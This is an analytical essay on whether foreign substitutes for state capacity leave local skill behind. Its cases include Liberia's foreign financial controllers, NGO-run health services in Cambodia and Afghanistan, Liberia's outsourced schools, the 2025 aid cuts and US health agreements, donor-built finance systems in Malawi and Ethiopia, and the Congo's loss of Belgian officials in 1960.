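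A second signature could also help measure what local staff can do alone, which most indicators of capacity don't capture. Suppose that Liberian managers approve 500 vouchers in a month and the controller rejects 100. If the controller rejects only ten a year later, local decisions have probably improved, and this would be visible before the foreigner leaves. An in-line official produces no such record because local staff don't make the decision first. The number of rejections could mislead if staff had only learned to make bad claims look right, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a voucher with all the correct papers can still be fraudulent. They also criticise the programme's indicators for mostly counting outputs.

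As well as granting or refusing approval, the controllers wrote manuals, drew up budgets and trained staff, so some of what Liberians learned came from ordinary teaching. The programme trained about 1,800 people, most of them on the job. Many did not regard this as training and wanted courses that would help them get better work, while the controllers needed people who could do a particular task immediately.

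The smooth handover depended partly on skills that the controllers had not taught. Most of the Liberians who took over at the state companies were already experienced financial controllers, and some had come back from abroad. Solomon Islands had far fewer people with those skills to recruit. The arrangement may still have made recruitment easier in Liberia, because new controllers arrived to find written rules and staff who were used to having requests refused.

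Foreign signatories need supervision too. The controller at the petroleum company took a possible local dealer on a software training trip to South Africa, which others saw as a conflict of interest. He left before his contract ended rather than face possible charges, and the contractor let him go. An in-line official who could authorize payments without a second signature could do more damage.

A foreign official who can only veto decisions can stop a bad payment but can't get neglected work done. In 2003, many offices in Solomon Islands had almost no staff to prepare work for a foreigner to approve or reject. The courts also had hundreds of cases that needed judges to hear them, not just countersign verdicts.

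## Clinics and schools run by NGOs and contractors

A foreign official who can refuse payments may protect a health budget, but patients still need people to treat them. Where few clinics or schools work, governments and donors often contract out the whole service. Suppose a health ministry lists the services every district should have, such as vaccinations, care in childbirth and treatment for malaria. An NGO agrees to provide them to 200,000 people for $4 per person per year, or $800,000 a year in total, and to raise the share of vaccinated children from 40 to 70 percent. Surveyors later visit households to check the results, and the ministry renews the contract or finds another provider.

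A ministry that contracts out its clinics can still choose the services, negotiate the price, check the results and dismiss a bad contractor. These jobs also take skill, but if a donor designs the package, pays the NGO directly and hires the surveyors, the ministry may do little more than sign the contract. Improvements in the clinics are therefore weak evidence that the ministry has become more capable.

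### Cambodia's district contracts

Cambodia came out of two decades of civil war with ruined clinics and fewer than a hundred health professionals, according to *Understanding contracting in Cambodia* (Vong, Raven and Newlands, 2015). From 1999 to 2003 the government tried two kinds of contract in a project. *Localizing Development* reports that the project covered 1.26 million people, about 11 percent of the population.

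| Arrangement | Staff | Drugs and supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting out (two districts) | The NGO could hire, fire and set pay, and ministry staff could take leave to join it | The NGO bought from any source |
| Contracting in (three districts) | The NGO managed ministry staff and could request transfers, but not hire or fire | The NGO used the government's supply system |
| Comparison districts | Government managers stayed in charge | Government managers used the government's supply system |

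The contracted-in and comparison districts both received a budget supplement, according to *Contracting for the Delivery of Primary Health Care in Cambodia*.

Districts were made eligible for contracts at random, so the results are fairly strong evidence of how contracting affected services. *Contracting for health* (2006) found that outcomes named in the contracts, mostly for mothers and children, improved by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) relative to the comparison districts. Other outcomes changed little, which suggests that contractors did what the contracts rewarded without neglecting the rest. Staff were absent less often, and more clinics offered 24-hour care.

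Running costs in contracted districts were almost twice those in ordinary districts, so some of the improvement may have come from money instead of management. But *Contracting for health* also found that private spending on health fell by about as much as public spending rose. Although the government and its donors spent more, the country as a whole may have spent little extra.

Cambodia is an especially useful case because the government later took the work back from NGOs. From 2004 to 2008, NGOs managed 11 health districts, while five others worked under contracts with their provincial health departments. In 2009 the government began replacing the NGOs with "special operating agencies", which are ordinary health districts with more control over their money and staff. Each agency signs a performance contract with its provincial health department and pays bonuses for meeting targets. By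 2013 there were 36 of these agencies.

Vong and colleagues interviewed officials, donors, managers and health workers about four of these districts. Most said that clinics were open day and night, staff treated patients better and more people came. This suggests that services did not collapse when the NGOs left. However, many of those interviewed had a stake in the scheme, and only districts that passed a test of their management could join it.

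Interviewees disagreed about whether the NGOs had taught anyone to manage. Some said ten years of working with NGOs had given local managers skill and confidence, while others said the NGOs had worked too independently to pass anything on. Bati district had never had a contractor, yet its clinics also began to offer care around the clock after it joined the scheme in 2010. Bonuses and clear rules may have mattered more there than anything learned from a contractor, although new districts got a year or two of help from an NGO.

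Cost was one reason for the change. A ministry official said that $10 million might pay for 10 facilities under NGOs, while $6 million could pay for 30 under the new system. By those figures, each NGO facility cost five times as much, but the measured ratio was about two to one, so the official was probably exaggerating. Health workers had also lost their civil-service status after four years or more with an NGO. Local officials resented their loss of control. One manager recalled that a district governor used to take four or five health workers along on trips until the contractor stopped this.

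In Cambodia, some health workers found it easier under government management than under a contractor to leave during working hours to treat private patients. Provincial officials were supposed to inspect each district every quarter but came only once or twice a year, partly because they had no budget for it, and district managers rarely punished anyone. The government seems to have been able to run these clinics before it could enforce its own contracts well.

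### Afghanistan's basic package

Afghanistan used contractors on a much larger scale. After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, about a quarter of Afghan children died before age five, according to *Factors influencing performance by contracted non-state providers implementing a basic package*. The health ministry drew up a Basic Package of Health Services and decided in 2003 to contract NGOs to deliver it. Some people objected that providing health care was the state's job, but *The role of the private sector in delivering essential packages* reports that donors encouraged the contracts.

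By 2007, 82 percent of Afghans lived in districts with such a contract. *Does contracting of health care in Afghanistan work?* cautions that this does not mean 82 percent could reach or use a clinic. A household survey in 2006 found lower child mortality than in 2000, but Afghanistan, unlike Cambodia, had no randomly chosen comparison districts. A new government took over and large amounts of foreign money arrived in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from using NGOs.

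The evidence that the ministry improved is better in Afghanistan than in many cases of contracting out. *Government stewardship of the for-profit private health sector in Afghanistan* calls the programme well executed and says that the ministry became better at managing, monitoring and evaluating contracts while the NGOs ran the clinics. In some provinces, the ministry gave the contract to its own provincial health office on the same terms as an NGO. This gave provincial officials practice in delivering services and officials in Kabul practice in buying them, which is close to the division of work that Collier later proposed for his public service authority.

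But the ministry's new skills covered only part of the health system. Private, for-profit providers accounted for nearly three-quarters of all health spending, with little or no oversight, and the ministry began to regulate them only in 2008. Supervising a few dozen NGOs that want their contracts renewed may not prepare a ministry to regulate thousands of pharmacies that would rather avoid inspection.

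*Overview and understanding of mental health and psychosocial support in Afghanistan* reports that NGOs delivered the package in 31 provinces before the government fell in 2021. In 2025, *Assessing the health workforce in Afghanistan* still described contracted NGOs as the main providers, under the ministry's supervision. It is good for patients that the contracts outlasted the government that first signed them, but after more than twenty years the ministry had still not taken over most of the clinics. It is unclear whether it could have done so, because neither the ministry nor its donors had tried this nationwide.

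### Privately run public schools in Liberia

The most detailed test comes from Liberia, where in 2016 the government handed the management of 93 public schools, with 8.6 percent of public school pupils, to eight companies and charities. *Beyond Short-term Learning Gains* (Romero and Sandefur, 2019) describes how researchers matched 185 eligible schools, mostly in pairs, and chose at random which would get an outside operator. The researchers picked pupils from enrolment lists made before the programme and followed them wherever they went, so an operator could not improve its results by getting rid of weak pupils.

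*Outsourcing Education* (Romero, Sandefur and Sandholtz, 2020) reports that pupils in the outsourced schools scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English and mathematics after one year. After three years, the difference was 0.16 in English and 0.21 in mathematics. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Children who had started in first grade could read about 15 words a minute instead of 11, but they would need to read at least 45 to understand a simple passage.

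The operators also had much more money. The government was already spending about $50 a year on each pupil, nearly all of it on teachers' pay, and wanted operators to add no more than $50. Operators reported adding an average of about $300 per pupil in the first year and $119 in the third. Even in the third year, with the government's $50 included, their schools had more than three times as much per pupil as ordinary schools. The ministry also gave these schools new graduates from its teacher-training institutes, and after three years they still had about two more teachers each than the comparison schools. The programme did not train additional teachers, so other schools could not all get the same advantage.

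Bridge International Academies, a for-profit company, removed large numbers of pupils from overcrowded classes in the first year, though most found places in nearby schools. By the third year, pupils from the outsourced schools as a whole were 3.3 percentage points less likely to be enrolled in any school than pupils in the other group, 85 percent of whom were enrolled. Bridge's schools accounted for most of this gap, but the pupils it had removed did not. The dropouts were mainly older pupils and girls, many of whom gave pregnancy as the reason. Bridge had taken over classrooms and teachers from secondary schools at a few of its sites, so some pupils may have had nowhere nearby to continue. Operators may also have been stricter in enforcing a national rule that pregnant girls must leave school until they have given birth.

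Learning gains depended heavily on the operator. Three of the eight produced no clear gain, while the other five produced gains of about 0.4 standard deviations. Street Child, a charity, raised scores and reduced corporal punishment without a measurable rise in dropout. The ministry could have used such results to replace the worst operators, which would have given it useful practice in running contracts.

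When the programme expanded in 2017, the ministry assigned more schools to Stella Maris, which had never taken control of those it already had. Bridge received 43 additional schools, more than any other operator. This was partly because philanthropists paid the operators directly, and some would give money only if particular operators took part. The ministry could not credibly threaten to drop an operator whose funder might leave with it. The ministry also failed to discover that another operator, More Than Me, had concealed the extent of its co-founder's sexual abuse of children before the programme began. Journalists revealed this in 2018.

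The signs were better inside the schools. Teachers remained civil servants, so the state did not lose them to the operators the way Cambodia's ministry had lost some of its health workers. After three years, the outsourced schools were more likely to be open on an ordinary school day, and their principals spent about 70 percent of their time on management, compared with 45 percent elsewhere. Such habits could outlast a contract, but the researchers measured them while the operators were still there. The improvement in teachers' attendance faded from 20 percentage points in the first year to about 7 in the third, a gain that could be due to chance. Romero and Sandefur suggest that teachers may have realized the operators could not punish them, because the government still paid their salaries.

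### Whether people stop asking the government

Critics of contracting also worry that people who get care from an NGO will stop demanding it from the state. *The Political Economy of NGO Service Provision* (Springman 2022) tested this in Uganda with a randomized health programme that an NGO ran alongside a similar government one. People with access to the NGO's services came to prefer NGO provision to the government's, but they took part in politics as much as before and considered the government just as legitimate.

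The programme also improved people's opinion of the president, apparently because they believed that powerful politicians decide where NGOs work. This weakens the claim that NGO services cut the tie between citizens and rulers. It is still a problem for accountability, because a president who gets credit for clinics that foreigners pay for has little reason to improve the ministry's own. The study measured only reactions to getting a service. People might react differently to losing one, and might blame the NGO, the donor or the president.

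### The aid cuts of 2025

In 2025 many people lost services that foreigners had paid for. Official aid from the main group of rich donor countries fell by 23.1 percent, the largest annual drop on record, and American aid fell by 56.9 percent, according to Capoani (2026) in *Development After Western Aid*. The Policy Center for the New South's *Historic Aid Cuts* reports that aid to Africa fell by more than 25 percent. In allAfrica's *Can Africa Survive the Global Aid Squeeze?* (2026), Gebrihet and Banik cite a projected further fall of 5.8 percent in 2026. They give Malawi as an example of a government exposed to such cuts, since donors have historically paid for close to 40 percent of its national budget.

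It is much harder to find out which services stopped. The United States ended 80 percent of its global health awards, according to Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026). But a count of awards does not show how many clinics closed, because one award might pay for nurses and another for consultants. Think Global Health's *Questions for the America First Global Health Strategy* reports that missing data make it hard to know what level of service remains, where the largest gaps are, or how the cuts have affected government health systems. Without a record of what each clinic did before and after, the cuts are a poor test of how dependent governments had become.

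Governments have not published much about the staff they took over either. In one clear case, Liberia's government decided to put 304 employees of ELWA Hospital on its central payroll. In allAfrica's *Elwa Hails 304-Worker Payroll Transition As Boost to Liberia's Health System* (2026), the hospital welcomes this as a significant investment in the health workforce. It is unclear whether the aid cuts prompted the decision. If the same people stay in the same jobs, the transfer mainly changes who pays them. It makes the service less dependent on donors only if the government can keep paying.

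### What the American health agreements require

The United States is replacing many of its old health grants with agreements between governments. The State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) says that less than 40 percent of American health aid reached frontline supplies and health workers. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, objected, much as critics of bypass aid do, to paying NGOs to run health systems "parallel and sometimes in conflict" with those of the host country (Gawel 2025, *State Kenya sign five year health deal*). Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025. Over five years, it is to take on the purchasing of medical supplies and the salaries of health workers paid by the United States.

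By 19 November 2026, 36 countries had signed, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. The terms vary, but a template described in Devex's *What to expect when you're expecting new global health agreements* offers American money for health workers if the government commits to taking over their salaries. The government must also contribute from its own budget instead of passing on money from another donor. For laboratory staff, a planning form, *Implementation plan*, includes a question about how a government will bring American-funded salaries into line with its own pay scale. That could reduce the pay of people who have other options, so some may leave before the government hires them, much as Deserranno and colleagues saw Ugandan health workers leave for an NGO.

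The agreements also cut American funding by an average of 58 percent compared with 2024, according to the Center for Global Development. Health Policy Watch's *United States to Cut Health Funding to 18 Countries 59% by 2030* puts the reduction at 97 percent for Rwanda, 84 percent for Liberia and 71 percent for Sierra Leone. The Center for Global Development has a lower figure for Liberia, 63 percent, probably because it averages the money over the whole agreement. In 11 of the 18 countries, the extra spending governments promised would not make up for the American cuts. Some of that spending must also go to American priorities, such as staff who track disease outbreaks, although a government might prefer to hire nurses.

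Kenny (2026), in *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements*, supports the general aim of the agreements but thinks they commit the poorest countries to funding and providing more than they can in the short term. He calls many of them contracts signed "under financial duress" by governments that cannot credibly promise to meet the terms. Kenny wants the United States to use other health funds Congress has already approved to keep lifesaving services going if a government falls short.

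Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia have refused to sign, mainly over American demands for health data, and Ghana's president called the terms "humiliating". For countries that did sign, Cullinan (2026), in *Despite The Deadline, US Bilateral Health Deals Not Ready For Implementation*, reports that the agreements were first due to start in April 2026 and then on 1 October, but that budgets and purchasing plans were still unfinished on the eve of the second date. The United States had provided temporary funding until then. It is therefore too early to say whether direct funding is giving ministries the practice that critics of bypass aid expected.

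### Missing money and missing skill

If services get worse under these agreements, the cause could be a shortage of money, though critics of substitution may say that years of NGO provision left ministries unable to run clinics. Suppose the United States has been paying $10 million a year for a country's HIV clinics and cuts this by 59 percent, or $5.9 million. If the government adds $3 million, the clinics are still $2.9 million short, and even an excellent ministry would have to close some of them or treat fewer patients.

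Skill is easier to judge where funding has stayed the same. If a ministry has the budget for drugs but they arrive six months late, it probably lacks people who can forecast demand and manage suppliers. If qualified nurses are at home because nobody can pay them, the country is short of money rather than skill. Each shortage can also worsen the other. For example, nurses who go unpaid for long enough will find other work or emigrate, and the ministry will then lack their skills even if the money returns.

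Any comparison of districts run by NGOs with districts run by officials would therefore have to match them on how much money they lost, as well as on their earlier capacity. Cambodia comes closest to such a comparison. Clinics there kept running after the NGOs left, but donors were still helping to pay for them.

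## Government information systems that donors build

A ministry can't get drugs to clinics on time unless it knows what the clinics used last month. In many fragile states, donors paid for the software that collects these figures, and for the systems that pay salaries and record spending. The government has to keep the software working after the contractor leaves.

A treasury system controls spending as well as recording it. When an education office orders $5,000 of desks, an official enters the order, and the system checks that the office has $5,000 left in its budget and reserves it. After the desks arrive, another official approves the invoice, the treasury pays it, and the payment appears in the accounts. A payroll system calculates each employee's pay from grade and allowances, ideally using the personnel records. A customs system calculates duty from an importer's declaration, and a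 health reporting system adds up clinics' monthly counts of patients, vaccinations and drug stocks.

The World Bank's *Financial Management Information Systems (FMIS)*, a web page last updated in July 2026, counts 171 projects in 87 countries since 1984. The finance systems themselves cost about $1.26 billion, or roughly $7.5 million per project.

### Keeping a system alive

If upkeep costs 15 percent of the purchase price each year, a $7.5 million system needs about $1.1 million a year. Within seven years, the government will have spent as much on upkeep as the donor spent on the system. The money pays for licences, replacement servers, electricity and the administrators who repair faults and make backups. The plan for Malawi's finance system called for 50 servers (Combaz 2015, *Implementing integrated financial management information systems*), and countries with frequent power cuts need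 generators too. Governments also struggle to keep administrators, because private firms pay them more.

A well-maintained server is of little use if the data on it are wrong. Someone has to enter every transfer, resignation and death, or the payroll system will go on paying people who have left. Officials also have to use the reports the system produces, because clerks have little reason to enter spending figures carefully if the minister never looks at them.

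Combaz found little rigorous evidence on how poor countries introduce finance systems, and the studies sometimes contradict each other. In 2009, one publication judged Uganda's system a success and another judged it a failure.

### Heeks's gap in Malawi's treasury

In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail*, Richard Heeks blames most failures on the gap between what a design assumes about an office and what the office is like. He compares the two under seven headings: information, technology, processes, objectives and values, staff and skills, management, and other resources such as time and money.

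Malawi's finance system is a good case for applying Heeks's headings. In the early 2000s the government gave up customizing one software package and bought another, which reached offices across the government fairly quickly. World Bank IEG, the Bank's evaluation office, later described how officials used it. The evaluators did not use Heeks's headings, and the design assumptions in the middle column below are inferred from the system's controls.

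| Heading | What the design assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Offices would enter every order before spending money | Some reportedly kept a separate register and updated the system only when they had to |
| Processes | The order would come first and the payment voucher after delivery | Some offices produced both at once, using provisional invoices |
| Objectives and values | Officials would want the controls to work | Some had an interest in avoiding them |
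| Management | The government would make every office comply | It did not enforce compliance |
| Technology and other resources | The government would pay for upkeep | The software became outdated, insecure and too weak for the number of transactions |
| Staff and skills | Officials would learn to use the system | They built up considerable skill over a decade |

The software worked, and staff learned to use it. The biggest gaps were in enforcement and in officials' motivation. The evaluators attribute the Cashgate scandal to collusion and a breakdown of accountability, not to a failure of the system. But the scandal made senior people lose confidence in the system, and the government began planning to replace it. The evaluators warned that a replacement might take three or four years to get working and would waste much of the skill that staff had gained on the existing system.

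Heeks's account is more useful for planning a system than for explaining a failure afterwards. A reform is supposed to change how an office works, so there is always some gap between the design and current practice, and an analyst who already knows that a project failed can easily find one. The account also has trouble explaining why systems that do seem to fit can fail. *The origins of failure* studies a ration-card system in Kerala, India, to explain how well-built software that matches its users' view of their work can still disappoint the people it is meant to serve.

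### High ratings and low estimates

Heeks estimated in 2003 that 35 percent of e-government projects in developing countries failed totally, 50 percent failed partially and 15 percent succeeded, according to *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014). The World Bank's ratings of its own finance-system projects look far more favorable. The *World Bank FMIS Database* (2026), which the Bank's public-finance team compiled and mdbreform.com republished, lists ratings for 126 closed projects.

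| Outcome rating | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 62 | 49% |
| Moderately satisfactory | 39 | 31% |
| Moderately unsatisfactory | 17 | 13% |
| Unsatisfactory | 8 | 6% |

The estimates differ partly because Heeks and the Bank define success differently. Heeks requires most of the groups involved to have reached their main goals without serious side effects, while the Bank rates a project against the project's own objectives. A working treasury system that half the ministries avoid could get a decent rating from the Bank and still be a partial failure by Heeks's definition. Heeks's estimates also cover e-government in general. Even so, the Bank's specialists are more pessimistic than its ratings would suggest. Hashim, Farooq and Piatti-Fünfkirchen write in *Ensuring Better PFM Outcomes with FMIS Investments* that the results "have often been disappointing".

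Poor preparation may be one reason. The World Bank's 2011 study *Financial Management Information Systems* looked at 55 completed projects. During preparation, 51 of them had no system design, 43 had no government technology strategy, 30 had no detailed timetable, and 18 had no training or other capacity building. Many projects presumably did this work later, but a donor who approves a loan before anyone has designed the system can only guess how long the project will take. Such projects take about seven years on average in developing countries, according to an evaluation of Ethiopia's budget reform. Reliable figures for the share that finished late are hard to find.

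It is harder still to find out how many systems lasted. The 2011 study relied on the World Bank's files and interviews with its project teams, and the Bank suggested that later studies ask governments which systems were still operating. *Global and ECA Trends in Digital Transformation of Public Finance* (Dener 2026) counts 193 finance systems in use by central governments, but only 30 percent of countries publish reliable data on budget results and on how much they use these systems. These figures come from an index of government technology that mostly records whether a system exists, often as reported by the officials who run it. A government could therefore score well for a system that exists but does not do its job, which Pritchett and de Weijer call form without function. Of the 28 economies in the index's lowest group, 19 are fragile or affected by conflict.

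*What We Can Learn from Tolstoy about FMIS* (Piatti-Fünfkirchen and Hashim 2018) proposes a better measure, the share of the budget that goes through the system and is subject to its controls. Suppose a government has a budget of $100 million. The system checks $55 million before payment, clerks enter another $25 million after it is spent, and donors spend the remaining $20 million through their own accounts. The system's reports cover $80 million, but it controlled only $55 million. By this measure, donors can weaken a system they paid for by spending outside it. World Bank IEG urged donors to Malawi to send their money through the government's system.

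### Ethiopia's home-made accounts

In January 1997 a Harvard team with American funding began to reform Ethiopia's budgeting and accounting. Officials were preparing budgets on spreadsheets, and the reports on actual spending were six years behind. The European Union was going to pay about €9 million for a complete system, but the money never arrived. So the team had two simple programs built in Addis Ababa with ordinary office database software, one to prepare the budget and one to keep the accounts.

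ARD, Inc.'s *Evaluation of the In-Service Training Program in Financial Management* (2006) found that the backlog had fallen from six years to one. By then, 171 federal offices used the accounting program. Meanwhile, the government was handing control of budgets to districts, which raised the number of budget offices from 64 to over 800. The evaluators credit the training of some 60,000 people more than the software, and say the project was right to study how clerks already worked before computerizing anything.

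The programs had weak security and could not work online, but local people could maintain them. Private companies had done most of the programming, one of them for about $900,000 over three years, so Addis Ababa had a pool of technicians who understood the government's systems. Malawi bought a more advanced package and then let it become outdated. The comparison is imperfect because Malawi also lacked money and enforcement, which cheap local software would not have fixed.

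Ethiopia's finance ministry could not have run its system alone either. The project employed 63 people to answer users' questions, fix faults, write new reports, make backups and train staff. ARD, Inc. concluded that the ministry had neither the structure nor the people to take over this work. Turnover among trainees was 30 percent, and most of those who left reportedly went to NGOs or private firms. If the 30 percent is an annual rate, about a third of a group would remain after three years. The committee that was supposed to oversee the reform had not met for over a year. The team had also started on a more sophisticated online system, which the evaluators thought was sound but likely to delay the rest of the work.

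The evaluators advised the ministry to hire local firms for programming as needed, because the ministry could not match private salaries. This seems sensible, and it also makes state capacity easier to achieve. A ministry does not have to write its own code if someone on its staff can describe what it wants, pay a local company and judge the work.

Peterson (2010), in *Reforming Public Financial Management in Africa*, argues that governments need stable "plateaus" suited to local conditions, and that reformers too often aim for summits of international best practice. He counts Ethiopia as a success. In a later book he says that its reforms stalled or went backwards after 2008, when the World Bank and the IMF had more influence. Allen (2015), in *Ups and Downs of PFM Reform in Ethiopia*, points out that Peterson had been consultant, implementer and evaluator of the earlier project, and that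 most of his evidence is anecdotal. The more independent 2006 evaluation supports his praise for the simple programs better than it supports the idea that Ethiopia could have kept them running without outsiders.

Ethiopia has since moved to a commercial Oracle package. The Ministry of Finance's undated page *Transforming Public Financial Management Through Technology* reports that 124 public bodies and branch offices use the package and that more than 83 government experts have had technical training. The page still lists "knowledge transfer to government staff" as unfinished. Modernizing the system was among the priorities when the government and its donors relaunched the reforms in November 2025, according to the ministry's *Ethiopia and development partners relaunch public financial management reforms*.

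### Rules that only the programmer understands

A working system can leave a ministry's staff knowing less about its rules. Suppose nurses in remote districts get an extra 15 percent unless they live in government housing. A clerk who calculates pay by hand has to know this. A consultant interviews the clerk and writes the rule into the payroll program. After that clerk retires, the remaining clerks may not know the rule, because they only enter the district and the type of housing and accept whatever figure appears.

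Five years after a consultant builds a ministry's payroll system, the cabinet may raise an allowance to 20 percent and drop its housing exception. If the consultant put the rule in a table that an administrator can edit, the change takes an afternoon. If the rule is written into the code, the ministry has to find the consultant, who can charge nearly anything. Until then, if a nurse complains that she is underpaid, nobody in the office can work out whether she is right.

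Something similar happened on a larger scale in Ethiopia, where the project team learned how the government's finances worked by documenting them, and much of that understanding stayed with the team. The team did leave manuals and technical specifications, which help successors trained to follow them. Combaz adds that when a government puts its accounts, payroll and purchasing in one database, a few specialists may end up controlling all of it, which creates new opportunities for corruption.

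### Whether software keeps routines going

Defenders of these systems can reply that clerks leave anyway, and that a routine is safer in software than in one person's memory. A new clerk sees the same screens as the last one, and the program can refuse an order that exceeds the budget. Ethiopia's experience gives this some support. Regions and federal offices produced their budgets and accounts on the simple programs for years despite heavy turnover, and the designers kept the screens similar in the online system so that staff would have less to relearn. But Ethiopia also had dozens of project staff to train each new group of clerks, so the software did not preserve the routine by itself. Software can also outlast a government. In Afghanistan, the Taliban inherited finance systems that donors had built.

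The argument also assumes that officials follow the routines built into the software. In Malawi, the personnel system contained a control that should have stopped ministries from creating unauthorized posts, but officials frequently bypassed the system.

In the illustrative model of lost practice, good software would lower d, the rate at which an office loses what it can do. It could also lower p, because clerks take part in fewer steps. A ministry could test which effect is larger by having staff calculate a sample of salaries by hand once a year and change a pay rule without calling the supplier.

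### Health data after the 2025 cuts

Many health ministries collect data from clinics with DHIS2, free software whose development the University of Oslo coordinates. Local programmers can adapt it, and ministries avoid the licence fees of a commercial package. They still need servers, administrators and clinic staff who send in the data. If a foreign grant pays for the server and the administrator, the ministry can lose both when the grant ends, even though it may still use the software.

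Household surveys depended more openly on outsiders. Since 1984 the United States had been the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which measure things such as child deaths and vaccination in dozens of countries. It ended the programme in early 2025, and the Gates Foundation later provided temporary funding to continue some of the work. National statistics offices had usually done the interviewing, while an American contractor helped with samples, questionnaires and data processing. Many of these offices can probably still send out interviewers, but drawing a sound sample and cleaning the results take rarer skills, and offices that have always had help with these may have had little practice.

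Much less public information is available on what happened to the routine systems, including how many lost their administrators and which governments took over paying for them. The damage may also be slow to appear. A national vaccination total can fall because fewer children were vaccinated or because fewer clinics reported, and a ministry needs a count of missing reports, or a survey, to tell which happened.

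## Colonial withdrawal and the replacement of European officials in Africa

The aid cuts of 2025 took money and expertise from governments that nationals were already running. Independence in Africa was a harsher test, because Europeans held most of the senior government posts. Some countries took a decade or more to replace these officials with nationals, a process called Africanization, while others lost nearly all their European officials within months.

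| Country and year of independence | First local head of government | Nationals in higher posts around independence | European officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1957 | 1952 | A majority | Left gradually |
| Guinea, 1958 | 1957, with limited powers | Few | France withdrew nearly all of them within months |
| Congo, 1960 | A week before independence | Almost none | Most fled within weeks |
| Nigeria, 1960 | 1957 | Many in the south, few in the north | Left gradually |
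| Tanganyika, 1961 | 1960 | 26 percent of senior and middle posts | Left over more than ten years |
| Kenya, 1963 | 1963 | 16 percent of posts above clerical level | Left gradually |
| Botswana, 1966 | 1965 | Few | The government kept many of them for years |

Countries defined higher posts differently, so the shares are only roughly comparable. The Kenyan figure comes from a minister's answer to the British parliament in Hansard (1963). Africans held 637 of about 10,000 higher posts in July 1960 and 1,564 in January 1963, eleven months before independence.

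Three of these countries had almost the same number of university graduates. The Congo had 17 and Botswana had 22 by the usual count. Mukandala's *Challenges of the Civil Service* gives 21 for Tanganyika, of whom 11 were African. Botswana had only about half a million people, so it had roughly 40 graduates per million, while Tanganyika and the Congo each had about one African graduate per million. Tanganyika's government kept working and the Congo's broke down, so a shortage of graduates can't explain the difference.

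### The Congo in 1960

After the Second World War, Belgian planners expected the Congo to become independent in 1985. At a conference in Brussels in January 1960, Belgian and Congolese leaders agreed on 30 June of that year. Belgium wanted to keep the ministries of finance, defence and foreign affairs, according to a booklet by Belgium's AfricaMuseum. The Congolese delegates proposed instead that Belgian civil servants who stayed should become advisers and technicians and take Congolese nationality. Neither side was planning for a government without Belgians. By a commonly quoted count, Congolese held three of about 5,000 senior civil-service posts.

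The army was no better prepared. No Congolese soldier ranked above warrant officer, although some had begun officer training in Belgium a few months earlier. The troops resented the lack of Congolese officers and their own low pay, especially after seeing what the new ministers earned. Soldiers mutinied within a week of independence. The prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, promised to promote every Congolese soldier by one rank and to end racial discrimination in the army, but attacks on Europeans spread.

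Rajeshwar Dayal, who led the United Nations mission from September, described what followed as a vicious circle in his *First Progress Report to the Secretary-General* (1960). He wrote that violence against Europeans brought in Belgian paratroopers, whose arrival frightened and angered Africans, and that many more Europeans then fled. Katanga, the richest mining province, declared its secession on 11 July. In September, President Joseph Kasa-Vubu and Lumumba dismissed each other. Parliament voted to cancel both dismissals, and the army became a fourth rival for power.

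Only about 200 of the roughly 760 European doctors in the Congo stayed, and there were no Congolese doctors to replace the others. By late September, fewer than 50 of the country's 400 hospitals had a doctor. Of 328 Belgian telecommunications technicians, 24 were left in October. In the ministries, junior staff promoted themselves into vacant jobs. Ten of the 27 top civil servants did not come to their first scheduled joint meeting.

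### Foreign replacements and Congolese trainees

The UN put all its civilian experts in the Congo under a single chief, although its agencies usually ran their own programmes. The UN's *Civilian Operations in the Congo* (1961) reports that foreign experts maintained telephone exchanges, guided aircraft and ran hospitals in the first year. They also kept the port of Matadi open by organizing dredging and pilots. This was large-scale capacity substitution, and many services would have stopped without it.

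Schools were harder to staff. The UN estimated that the Congo might need 1,500 foreign teachers, and it agreed to recruit up to 500. Formal requests and unofficial estimates from the provinces came to 272. Fighting reduced the plan to 105, and about a third of the recruits refused to come after new disturbances. By mid-March 1961, 69 had arrived. Of the 64 who stayed, 29 were from Haiti.

Continuing to hire foreigners would have been expensive. Secondary schools had employed about 2,500 Europeans, and a foreign teacher for the upper classes cost more than 400,000 Congolese francs a year. At that price, replacing them all with other foreigners would have cost about 1 billion francs a year, or roughly a third of the government's expected revenue. The UN calculated that replacing them with Congolese would take at least 250 new teachers a year for ten years, but only 742 pupils were in the upper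 classes of Congolese secondary schools. If all of them had become teachers, they would have met the need for about three years, and none would have been left for other professions.

Medicine had a quicker solution because the Congo already had "medical assistants", who had completed up to four years of secondary school and six years of medical studies but could not practise as doctors. The UN and the World Health Organization sent about sixty of them to France to qualify, which was expected to take three or four years. The local university would have needed nearly a century to train enough doctors at its existing rate of admission. Ghani and colleagues' advice to begin with an inventory of the people who remain would have been useful here, because colonial job titles had concealed a good deal of skill.

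About 1,000 Congolese enrolled in UN courses within the country in the first year, and about 90 went abroad. Instructors on an air-traffic course said their students regularly earned higher marks than students elsewhere. The report does not cover how trainees did in their jobs, so we can't tell from it how many learned to run a service alone.

Politics also hindered training. When a foreign government offered to train weather forecasters, the UN could find only six Congolese who qualified. The six then waited a month because no one in the government could approve their departure. In another progress report, the UN complained that the authorities were preoccupied with politics and had taken no practical measures on the economy despite repeated warnings. UN experts could not decide which Congolese leader had the right to sign any foreign exchange rules they drafted.

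### How much the missing Belgians explain

Hospitals closed and radio stations went silent fairly clearly because the Belgians left. The government's financial crisis had several causes. In the first year of independence, the authorities in the capital, Léopoldville, spent about 10.5 billion francs and took in about 4 billion. A shortage of tax officials presumably reduced revenue, but revenue also fell because Katanga had seceded and two other provinces stopped sending in taxes. The government was also spending about 3 billion francs a year on the army, and new laws raised many public employees' pay by half.

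The UN observed that most private companies had remained organized while the government's administration almost collapsed. Katanga's export earnings also stayed fairly steady. The province kept many of its Belgian officials, but it also had copper, a large mining company and Belgian military support, so the officials' presence may not explain the difference. Mineral wealth helped keep Katanga's administration running and gave its leaders the means to secede, and the secession made the rest of the Congo poorer.

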